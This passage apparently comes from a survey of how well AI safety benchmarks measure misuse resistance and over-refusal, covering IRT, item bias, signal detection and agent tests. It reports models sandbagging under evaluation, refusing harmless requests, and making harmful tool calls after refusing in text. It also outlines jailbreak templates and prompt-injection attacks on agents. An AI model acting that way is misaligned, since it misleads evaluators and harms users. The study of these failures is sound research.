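Phrase matching could contribute to the 0.58 correlation between θ values on AdvBench and Health-ORSC. A model that often uses stock refusal phrases will score high on AdvBench, and also on Health-ORSC if refusals count as passes there. But if answers count as passes, the same habit will lower its Health-ORSC score and push the correlation below zero. In that case, the positive correlation would be evidence against this method effect.

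The paper doesn't specify which replies count as passes on Health-ORSC-Bench. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed the benchmark to measure over-refusal and safe completion on health questions, so refusal can't always be the best reply. The method explanation is therefore plausible but unproven.

AdvBench's content may also explain why it doesn't share the strong trade-off with over-refusal that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have. Its requests are so openly harmful that a model might refuse nearly all of them without being strict about less obvious ones.

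The paper's appendices don't settle the question. They vary the number of factors and the form of the IRT model, but none of them changes a benchmark's judge. The direct analysis of items has the same limit, since all the items in a benchmark share a judge. A better test would be to rescore the saved replies to AdvBench and Health-ORSC with a language-model judge, which would take about 96,000 verdicts for 134 models. If AdvBench then moved to the same factor as HarmBench, the contextual-harm factor would have been largely a product of phrase matching.

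Judges also differ in how much noise they add. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected replies from the same models again, the verdicts typically changed for 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA, which was judged with a similarity measure. Some of the distance between TruthfulQA and the other benchmarks could therefore be noise.

Even the strictness factor could partly reflect judge error. If a judge mistakes a model's evasive answers for refusals, the model's HarmBench score goes up and its OR-Bench-Hard score goes down. This would strengthen the negative correlation between the two scores, although it is unlikely to explain all of a correlation near -0.7.

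### The parts of HarmBench

A benchmark that uses a single judge avoids differences between judges, but it can still measure several traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues looked for a single trait of refusing harmful requests in HELM Safety, using public results for 81 models from June 2026.

Four of the five datasets in HELM Safety could plausibly measure this trait. Three of them (Anthropic Red Team, Simple Safety Tests and the harmful part of XSTest) are saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, has scores that still vary enough to analyse.

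GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had each graded the safety of every reply on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it full marks. This left 398 items on which the tested models' results differed. They fitted several versions of IRT to four fifths of the results and used each to predict the rest.

The error measure is log-loss, the average of -ln(p), where p is the probability that the version assigned to the actual outcome. Lower values are better. Predicting the overall pass rate of 67% every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

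| Version | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One trait, with difficulty and discrimination | 0.470 |
| One trait, with difficulty only | 0.330 |
| One trait, with difficulty, discrimination and a minimum chance of passing | 0.322 |
| Two to ten traits, chosen by the software | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three traits, one for each type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven traits, one for each harm category | 0.255 |

The three types of request are standard, contextual (which come with a longer passage of text), and copyright (which ask for protected material). One trait predicts a great deal, but giving each type its own trait beat the best one-trait version in all five random splits of the data. Log-loss fell from 0.322 to 0.258, which corresponds to raising the probability given to the actual result from about 72% to about 77%.

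The 0.470 in the top row shouldn't count as evidence for extra traits. A version with discrimination includes the difficulty-only version as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well. It fits much worse according to the paper's fit statistics, probably because the software failed to find a good solution. The comparison with 0.322 is fairer, though the same software produced that figure.

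Some of the 81 entries are nearly the same model. DeepSeek-R1 appears once with its reasoning shown and once with it hidden, and two Claude models appear with and without extended thinking. If one entry's result on an item is held out, the result from its near-duplicate can help predict it. Extra traits might partly capture these similarities between related models, which is a reason to trust the versions based on request types more than those in which the software chose the traits.

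The copyright trait is the most distinct of the three, correlating at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two, which correlate with each other at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A model may therefore pass a copyright item because it can't recall the text rather than because it refused.

They then removed the copyright items and compared one trait with two. The log-loss was 0.293 with one trait and 0.278 with separate traits for standard and contextual requests. Two traits again did better in all five splits, but the gain was about a quarter of its earlier size. The one-trait version was also the kind that had fitted so badly before, and the paper doesn't report the other one-trait versions for this smaller set.

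The remaining split is also between two ways of asking, and for many purposes the way of asking is part of the test method. The split is therefore weak evidence that models have several kinds of resistance to misuse.

The seven harm categories are more relevant than the three request types to whether models resist different harms separately. Except for copyright, the category traits mostly correlate at about 0.65 to 0.85, and using all seven improves predictions by only 0.003 over using the three request types. On this benchmark, a model that resists cybercrime requests will usually resist chemical and biological ones too. But the same judges scored all seven categories and the prompts came from one team, so the correlations may overstate how closely the traits are related.

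HarmBench's mixture of traits may not matter much for a rough ranking of models. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 17 randomly chosen HarmBench items reproduced the ranking from all 400 with a rank correlation of 0.92. Either a dominant general trait or the wide range of models they tested would explain this. The smaller traits matter more for claims about one type of request or about two models with similar total scores.

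### Items on which matched models differ

If refusal were the only trait behind HarmBench scores, two models with the same level of it (θ) should have the same chance of passing any given item, whoever built them. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when models from different developers have the same θ but different chances of passing it. One developer's models may be safer overall, and so have higher average scores, without any DIF, as long as θ accounts for the difference on every item.

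Stewart and colleagues looked for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by θ, then compared the developers within each band. For each item, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the bands:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}$$

In band s, A and B are the numbers of one developer's models that pass and fail the item, C and D are the same counts for the other developer, and N is the total. If eight of one developer's ten models in a band pass an item and two of the other's five do, the odds of passing are 4 to 1 and 2 to 3, so the odds ratio is 6. A ratio near 1 in every band would mean no DIF.

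With hundreds of items, some large ratios will occur by chance. The researchers therefore simulated 5,000 sets of results without any DIF, recorded the largest ratio in each, and flagged only real items whose ratios exceeded 95% of those maximums.

This test flagged 13 items when models were matched on a single θ for the whole benchmark, and one when they were matched separately for standard, contextual and copyright items. A second test, which used θ directly instead of bands, flagged 17 items with the single θ and two with separate matching.

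Matching models on an overall score can create such flags. Suppose one developer's models are strong on copyright and weak on contextual requests, while the other's have the opposite pattern and the same total. Matching on the total would pair models that differ on copyright, so the copyright items would look biased. Matching on the copyright trait instead would remove the difference.

The fall from 13 to one probably overstates the improvement. Under a looser cut-off, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each item, the flags fell from 94 to 50, and chance alone would produce about 20. Stewart and colleagues also warn that the separate θ values come from the same items being tested, so they may absorb real differences between developers. With only 11 models in one group, the test could easily miss differences.

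Matching models within each harm category still left two of the 67 cybercrime items flagged, or four under the second test. This might reflect a real difference in how the companies train their models to handle cyber requests. The paper reports only how many items differed, not which company's models did better on them.

### Models with an unlikely pattern of replies

Researchers can use DIF tests to find unusual items and person-fit tests to find unusual models. A model that refuses the harder items in a benchmark should usually refuse the easier ones as well. IRT gives a probability for each reply, so a researcher can calculate how likely a model's whole pattern of replies is at its estimated θ and flag very unlikely patterns.

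Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this as a test for sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance. A system prompt told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, so that they would look safer than normal. The instruction applied to every HarmBench request, only to the model's weakest harm category, or only to requests with a trigger phrase.

The person-fit test caught 90% of the runs in which the caution was limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger, at a false-positive rate of 10%. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the caution applied to every request, because a model that becomes stricter everywhere looks like an ordinary strict model. Comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of those runs, but this requires an estimate from when the model behaved normally.

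A false-positive rate of 10% is high for a rare behaviour. If 10 of 200 models sandbagged selectively, the test would flag about nine of them and 19 honest models. The experiment also used prompt instructions, with about 30 runs for each of three conditions. A model trained to hide its behaviour could be much harder to catch. Person-fit would also not correct for ordinary test recognition if recognising the test made a model more cautious on every prompt.

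### Why one pair agrees at 0.89

The correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is compatible with the weak agreement that Desai and colleagues often found among refusal tests, because one pair of benchmarks can agree closely even if many others don't. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found weaker agreement across more tests, with an average correlation of 0.57 in their cluster of five harm benchmarks.

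The two studies differed in other ways as well.

| | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Desai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tests labelled as refusal | 5 | 10, including one multiple-choice test |
| Models compared | 134 | 53 |
| Temperature | 0 | 1 |
| Longest reply to a refusal test | 1,024 tokens | 200 tokens |
| Correlation | Pearson, between θ values | Spearman, between scores |

The choice of benchmarks probably explains most of the difference. Desai and colleagues' ten scores come from more varied tests, some of which use jailbreaks or non-English requests. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are unusually similar, since both mostly use single, plain English requests and have a language model judge the reply.

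The judges probably explain less of it, since Desai and colleagues also scored HarmBench and SORRY-Bench with the judges that their makers recommend.

Results may depend on which HarmBench items a study uses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 items, of which 196 were standard requests. The remaining 100 match the number of contextual requests in HarmBench, so the study seems to have left out the copyright requests. Desai and colleagues don't mention removing them. If copyright requests mainly measure memorisation, including them would lower HarmBench's correlation with other refusal tests.

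Short replies and random sampling add noise, but noise alone couldn't reduce a strong correlation to zero. If the true correlation were 0.89 and both tests had a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation would still be about 0.71. The result also depends on the type of correlation, because Pearson correlations between θ values give more weight to extreme models, and a few very strict or very permissive models can raise them.

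With 134 independent models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.89 would run from about 0.85 to 0.92. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are related, and 36 of the original 192 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench still probably agree to a large extent. Desai and colleagues have released their scores, so others can calculate the correlation between the same two benchmarks across a different set of models and settings.

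## Telling resistance from over-refusal and from lack of ability

A model can get a good misuse-resistance score by refusing anything that looks suspicious or, on some tests, by being too weak to carry out the harmful request. In both cases the score is poor evidence that the model recognises harmful requests and declines them.

### Harmless look-alikes as a check

A test of over-refusal also checks discriminant validity, because a model that simply refuses a lot will do well on harmful prompts and badly on harmless ones. The two sets of prompts have to look alike for this to work. Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's safe questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types, such as figures of speech or violence in video games. They then made unsafe versions with as few changes as possible. For example, they changed a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) into one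 about killing a person, and a model that reacts to the word "kill" will treat the two questions alike.

Scores on only the safe or only the unsafe questions in XSTest would be misleading. An early version of Mistral 7B fully refused only two of the 250 safe questions (0.8%), but it also complied with some of the most unsafe ones. Adding a system prompt about safety reduced its unsafe answers but raised its full refusals of safe questions to 9.6%.

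OR-Bench automates this process. Cui and colleagues had a language model with few safety restrictions write harmful prompts and then rewrite each as five harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. In a comparison with expert labels, the panel wrongly passed 16% of the toxic prompts. If a tenth of the rewritten prompts were toxic, about 1.8% of those that passed would be toxic.

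That is a small share of 80,000 prompts, but the hard subset contains only prompts that at least three leading models refused. This selection would tend to concentrate the truly harmful prompts left in the dataset in the subset, unless later checks removed them. A strict model would then lose marks for correctly refusing some prompts.

### Discrimination and strictness

The simplest joint score subtracts a model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from its refusal rate on harmful ones. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero.

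Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, gives two numbers instead of one. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

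where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. The criterion, c, measures strictness, and a lower value means that the model refuses more readily. The following table applies the formulas to five invented models.

| Model | d′ | c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
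|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Moderate | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Strict | 2 | -0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Undiscerning | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| Discerning | 3 | 0 | 93% | 7% |

The strict and discerning models would tie on a benchmark of harmful requests, although the strict one turns away more than four times as many ordinary users. A joint score can also miss a difference between models. The lenient and strict models have the same d′, but the lenient one lets through 31% of harmful requests and the strict one 7%. A developer worried about a catastrophic misuse might reasonably prefer the strict model, so it makes sense to report the refusal rates for harmful and ordinary requests separately.

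Refusal and over-refusal tests can have a strong negative correlation just because models differ in how readily they refuse. The lenient, moderate and strict models in the table are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but a refusal test would rank them in exactly the opposite order from an over-refusal test that rewards answering. If the models differed only in this ability (d′), the two tests would rank them identically.

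Real models differ in both. If each test's score is put on the z scale, with higher values better, the refusal score is d′/2 − c and the over-refusal score is d′/2 + c. Their covariance, which has the same sign as their correlation, is then

$$\frac{\text{Var}(d')}{4} - \text{Var}(c)$$

So the correlation is negative when models differ mostly in strictness, positive when they differ mostly in discrimination, and zero when the two balance. Its value depends on which models a study includes as well as on the tests. This is another reason to be cautious about Desai and colleagues' inference that refusal and over-refusal are separate traits.

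### Why studies disagree about the trade-off

Cui and colleagues found that 32 older models differed widely in strictness. Models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Later releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo likewise refused fewer prompts of both kinds. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found strong negative correlations between HarmBench or SORRY-Bench and the hard part of OR-Bench, which are also consistent with differences in strictness.

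Deniz and colleagues saw a similar pattern on their new prompts and concluded that current training can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. The correlation alone is not enough to support this. Models could all have a d′ of 3, which is very good discrimination, and still show the same correlation because their developers chose different levels of strictness.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open models (-0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly -0.46 to 0.41). Two small models depart from the usual trade-off. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, refused 41% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the toxic ones. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the toxic ones.

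Part of the difference comes from the definition of harm. This study counted a reply as harmful only if its content was unsafe, so a model could answer a toxic prompt harmlessly without penalty. A test that counts every non-refusal as a failure ties the score more closely to strictness. The paper's conclusion that refusal rates are almost uninformative about safety is fair for these 21 models, but the opposite result in other groups is equally valid.

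Gupta and Tanwisuth tested strictness more directly by changing only the system prompt. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of instruction, such as to refuse anything that might enable harm or to answer directly where possible. All 13 models had a lower c when told to refuse than when told to answer, with the average falling from 0.55 to 0.30. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, which is typical of their results, this drop would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. The effects on d′ were smaller, and the same change in instruction raised it in some models and lowered it in others.

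A company could therefore improve its model's refusal score by adding a sentence to the system prompt, even if the model became no better at recognising harm. But models also differed greatly in d′, so refusal scores don't measure strictness alone.

These estimates have two problems. Most of the harmful requests came from HarmBench and all the harmless ones from XSTest, so d′ partly measures how easily a model distinguishes two differently written datasets. Also, the three leading models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

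A benchmark can also pair harmless look-alikes with a small set of requests that any safe model should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on biological research prompts, includes 15 such requests. Eight of the models tested refused them at least 95% of the time, so when one of these models answers a legitimate research question, it is probably distinguishing that question from a harmful one. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused the 15 requests at most 1.3% of the time, so their low refusal rates on the research questions are not evidence of good judgment.

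Llama 3.3 70B is a surprising member of that group because it gave no harmful replies to the direct general requests in ForesightSafety Bench. Differences in topics and judges may fully explain this, but a model can also answer a harmful request without providing anything harmful.

### Willingness and usefulness

For an attacker to benefit, the model has to comply and the answer has to be useful:

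$$\Pr(\text{useful harmful help}) = \Pr(\text{complies}) \times \Pr(\text{useful} \mid \text{complies})$$

Suppose model X complies with 80% of harmful requests, but only 10% of those answers are useful. Model Y complies with 20%, and 60% of those answers are useful. X then gives useful help on 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of requests and Y on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. A benchmark that counts refusals would rank Y as much safer, while one that counts useful answers would rank X as safer. Both rankings would be correct for what they measure, but neither would show that either model is especially vulnerable to a particular kind of harm.

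Under StrongREJECT's partial-credit formula, a model's average score equals its compliance rate times the average quality of its compliant replies. Souly and colleagues designed the benchmark after trying to reproduce a published jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases overestimated harm by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT's written rubric overestimated it by 0.01. When jailbreaks were ranked by how well they worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rubric's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking, and the phrase search's ranking had a correlation of -0.39. The jailbreaks that most often avoided a refusal therefore tended to be among the less useful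 ones.

StrongREJECT's questions require only modest ability, though. Souly and colleagues chose ones that a moderately capable model could answer and for which a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. A strong current model should have little trouble with them once it complies. The quality term would therefore barely vary among such models, so StrongREJECT would mostly measure willingness. It also can't show whether a model could help with something much harder, such as developing a weapon.

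The usefulness term also has a selection problem. Testers can judge only the answers a model gives, and it may refuse exactly the requests it could answer best. To measure its ability separately, they need either a version of the model without safety training or harmless tasks that require the same skill.

### Lost answer quality after a jailbreak

Souly and colleagues used both approaches. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests given to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, and to ordinary exam questions given to GPT-4o. Neither model had much reason to refuse, so any drop in answer quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers.

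Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and marked the results. If B is the original model's accuracy and J is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers, then

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{B-J}{B}$$

Llama 3.1 70B solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems before it was instructed to refuse them. The most damaging of eight jailbreaks reduced its accuracy to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%. An attack that only cancelled the instruction caused no loss, so the model still had the ability to solve the problems and the other jailbreak had interfered with that ability.

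The tax had no clear relation to how often a jailbreak succeeded. This matters for comparing attacks because the share of questions an attacker gets answered correctly is success rate × B × (1 − tax). With B at 94%, an attack that always succeeds but has a 91% tax yields correct answers to 8% of questions, while an attack that succeeds half the time with no tax yields 47%.

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, was about as high in a 405-billion-parameter Llama model as in an 8-billion-parameter one. By contrast, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 33.1% on average but that of the much stronger Opus 4.6 by only 7.7%. The paper advises developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. The two studies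 used different attacks, and both used stand-ins for harmful tasks.

If the tax keeps shrinking, refusal-based and usefulness-based benchmarks should agree more about leading models than they did about older ones. They could still disagree badly about a group that includes weak models.

### WMDP and general ability

WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge and does not measure whether a model is willing to help with misuse. It also covers only part of a model's potential for misuse. Zhu and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering raised average accuracy by 1 percentage point on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25 points on a difficult science test. The biology section therefore seems to test recall more than problem-solving.

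Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how closely results on safety tests follow general ability. The title is their term for presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks and calculated the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. They used this combination, called the first principal component, which explained about 71% of the variance, as each model's ability score. They then correlated the ability scores with results on safety tests, all scored so that higher meant safer.

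| Test | Rank correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | -0.314 |
| HarmBench, first automated attack | -0.428 |
| HarmBench, second automated attack | -0.284 |
| WMDP, biology | -0.875 |
| WMDP, chemistry | -0.811 |
| WMDP, computer security | -0.860 |

The WMDP correlations are stronger than the average correlation of 0.675 between two of the ability benchmarks. A model that knows more in general also knows more about hazardous subjects, as one would expect if WMDP is a valid knowledge test. Using WMDP to measure a model's tendency to refuse would be a serious failure of discriminant validity, because the model with the safest score would usually be the one that knew the least.

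WMDP scores are more informative when researchers compare a model before and after an attempt to delete hazardous knowledge, or compare it with other models of similar ability. A score that is unusually low given the model's general ability is worth investigating, although refusals can also lower the score.

The jailbreak correlations are much weaker, and Ren and colleagues concluded that these tests measure something other than ability. That seems broadly right, but with only 26 models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of -0.314 runs from about -0.63 to 0.08. The negative sign is also ambiguous, because HarmBench's judge counts a reply as a successful attack only if it is an example of the harmful behaviour. Weaker models may therefore have looked safer partly because they failed at the task.

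The models dated from 2024 or earlier and ranged from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters. A range that wide tends to strengthen correlations with ability. Ai2's newer analysis still supports the main distinction, since WMDP scores mostly followed general reasoning and HarmBench scores mostly followed safety.

### Whether inability counts as safety

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that looked safe because it lacked ability. The researchers gave ten AI agents the same base model, which had learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, and told each agent to train the best model it could. The instructions did not mention safety. Before the agents trained it, the base model did well on a test of honesty and on FORTRESS, a test of dangerous requests, because it seldom answered coherently.

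On StrongREJECT, three of the trained models scored higher for harmful help than the base model. Dividing each model's score by the share of requests it did not refuse gives a rough estimate of the quality of its replies to those requests.

| Model | Refused | StrongREJECT score (0 to 100) | Implied quality of other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61% | 16.9 | 0.43 |
| Trained by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54% | 43.6 | 0.95 |
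| Trained by Grok 4.7 | 63% | 34.4 | 0.93 |
| Trained by Muse Spark 1.3 | 64% | 31.4 | 0.87 |

Two of these models refused slightly more often than the base model but still scored about twice as high because their answers were better. Counting refusals would not have shown this change. FORTRESS also reports a case of over-refusal, in which the model with the lowest risk score refused 22.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA's own trained version of the base model.

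One reply is that the reason a model fails to help doesn't matter to a potential victim. If a model can't explain how to make a weapon, nobody will make one with its instructions. On this view, the product of willingness and usefulness is the right measure of the risk from a particular model as it stands, and a tester who ignored inability would overstate the danger.

Inability may protect better than refusal against someone who keeps asking. Suppose that model X can do 10% of harmful tasks and model Y can do 60%, that these limits are fixed, and that each new request has the same independent chance of compliance as before. After ten tries per task, X has helped with about 10% of the tasks and Y with about 54%, although X was only slightly safer on the first try.

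The protection that comes from a model's lack of ability is easily lost, though. In *RSI Arena*, less than a week of training turned the base model into a competent assistant, and one agent stopped after 12 hours. Anyone can do the same with a model whose weights are public. A company that reports a low harm score for a weak model also has little reason to expect one from a stronger successor, unless it knows how much of the score came from refusals.

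Whether a model resists misuse through refusal or inability also depends on the kind of harm. Almost every current model can write an abusive message, so the outcome depends on whether the model refuses. Inability more plausibly prevents misuse for biological weapons or difficult cyber-attacks, where one mistake can ruin the whole attempt. Two models could therefore have the same overall score even if one refuses harassment requests and the other tries hard technical ones and fails.

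## Whether chat tests and agent tests agree about misuse

Agent tests measure willingness and ability together and, unlike chat tests, cover actions. A chatbot that agrees to help steal medical records can at most explain how, while an agent with access to the records can find and email them to someone. If resistance to misuse is a single trait, models that refuse such requests in a chat should also refuse to act on them.

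### What four agent tests measure

| Test | Situation | Safe result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | The user asks for a harmful task that takes several tools | The agent completes little of the task |
| InjecAgent | The user asks for something harmless, but a tool returns text with an attacker's instruction in it | The agent ignores the instruction |
| AgentDojo | The same kind of attack, inside simulated email, messaging, travel and banking systems | The attacker's goal isn't reached |
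| R-Judge | The model reads a record of what an agent did earlier | The model correctly labels the record as safe or unsafe |

Only AgentHarm tests misuse by the user. In R-Judge the model doesn't act at all, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo test prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The victim is usually the user. In Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a public version of AgentDojo, a user might ask who else is coming to a networking event, while planted text tells the agent to delete a file. NIST, the US standards agency, added more serious goals, such as getting the agent to download and run an unknown program.

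AgentHarm gives partial credit on each harmful task and reports refusals separately. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), a run counts as refused if the agent refuses at any point. An agent that sends a fraudulent email and then refuses to continue could therefore count as refusing and still earn a harm score above zero.

Many agent-safety benchmarks are not about misuse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 of them by the main source of danger. That source was a harmful request from the user in only four benchmarks and an attack planted in the agent's surroundings in 13. The rest mostly test groups of agents, pressure to break rules, or the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown.

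### The same requests in chat and with tools

The most direct comparison keeps the request the same and changes only whether the model has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave five open models each of 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law twice, once in a chat and once with tools such as one for retrieving patient records. Fixed rules marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected data or left out a required approval.

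| Model | Refused in chat | Made an unsafe call with tools | Made an unsafe call after refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |

The last column covers only requests that the model had refused in chat. Llama and Qwen refused nearly the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen made almost twice as many unsafe calls. The chat and tool rankings of the five models correlate at -0.10, but five models are far too few to estimate a correlation.

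Command R looks safest with tools mainly because it seldom uses them. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Even on harmless requests, it used tools 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama.

The requests in the tool version named specific tools and the chat requests did not, so some of the unsafe calls may be due to the new wording rather than the access to tools. Adding safety rules to the system prompt also lowered the figure in the last column, proportionally more for Gemma (from 25% to 3%) than for Qwen (from 63% to 39%).

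A model can even refuse a request in its text and act on it through a tool call in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found this in leading models. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found it in open models, which sometimes refused in text after they had already made the call. A judge that read only the final text would count such a run as safe.

Some evidence links refusing harmful requests in chat to withholding harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* reports that training on 80 written refusals, with no tools involved, sometimes made models withhold harmful calls too. But the same training made two other models stop using tools on harmless requests, and the experiment ran only once for each model.

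### Agreement between AgentHarm and StrongREJECT

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared agent tests with a chat test across more models. They ran the four agent tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using the official scoring programs. For the chat test, they gave the models 50 StrongREJECT prompts, each under three well-known jailbreak templates. One asks the model to play an unscrupulous character, another forbids the usual refusal phrases, and the third tells it to begin its reply with words of agreement.

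General ability can make two tests agree or disagree for reasons unrelated to safety. Wang and colleagues therefore measured each model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They removed the part of each safety ranking that these two scores predicted, then correlated what was left.

After adjustment for ability, scores on AgentHarm and the jailbroken StrongREJECT prompts correlated at 0.72 across 19 models. The adjustment probably made little difference, since ability correlated at only 0.08 with safety on the StrongREJECT prompts.

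Agreement between AgentHarm and StrongREJECT is convergent evidence because both test whether a model goes along with a user's harmful request, but they use quite different methods. AgentHarm checks a series of tool calls against a list of steps, while StrongREJECT rates a single written answer. InjecAgent's method is much closer to AgentHarm's, since both give an agent simulated tools, but it tests a different trait. AgentHarm and InjecAgent correlated at -0.33, before any adjustment for ability. Sharing a trait therefore mattered more than sharing a method, as Campbell and Fiske's third criterion requires. This was not the case in ForesightSafety Bench.

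After the adjustment, the correlation with the StrongREJECT results was 0.21 for InjecAgent and -0.11 for R-Judge. AgentHarm also had little relation (0.13) to whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios. So the agreement seems to be about compliance with harmful requests, and it doesn't make AgentHarm a test of general safety.

Over-refusal doesn't seem to explain the agreement. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (-0.01 across 17 models) between refusing XSTest's harmless questions and safety on AgentHarm, although with so few models they could easily have missed a moderate one.

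AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so weak models could score well. When Wang and colleagues replaced its score with the share of tasks each model refused, the correlation with StrongREJECT fell only slightly, to 0.67, which suggests that most of the agreement comes from refusals.

The choice of templates affected the result more. With the role-play template alone, the correlation dropped to 0.50 because 11 of the 22 models refused every request and so tied for the top score.

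The correlation of 0.72 between StrongREJECT and AgentHarm scores is very uncertain. When Wang and colleagues resampled the eight developers behind the models, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, which covers anything from weak agreement to near-identical rankings. Two of the models with StrongREJECT results, Command R and Qwen 2.5 7B, had no usable AgentHarm score. Including them could put the correlation anywhere from 0.46 to 0.78, depending on their scores. If both had been very safe, the 95% interval would include zero.

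Each model was also tested only once on each benchmark, so the results don't show how much the rankings would change on a second run. Wang and colleagues later added newer models to the StrongREJECT comparison but didn't test those models on AgentHarm. The agreement may not hold for current models, especially if most of them now refuse nearly every request in both tests.

### Why three agent tests rank models differently

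Eighteen models had usable scores on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, and the three rankings were quite different. The table shows five of these models, and higher scores mean safer. The R-Judge column shows specificity, the share of harmless records the model correctly labelled harmless.

| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
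| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Of the 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B is the safest on AgentHarm and the worst on R-Judge. On R-Judge, it labeled 96% of the harmless records dangerous and barely distinguished them from the dangerous ones.

Nobody had good reason to expect these tests to agree, so their disagreement is not a failure of convergent validity. A model may follow a planted instruction because it can't distinguish the user's words from someone else's, yet still refuse an openly criminal request from the user. Another may identify danger in a record of past actions but ignore similar danger when acting. The results do rule out using any one of these scores as a substitute for the others, as a developer does when choosing a model by a single "agent safety" number.

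Small samples of test items are unlikely to explain the differences. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark in half, compared the halves, and estimated that each full test had a reliability of at least 0.96.

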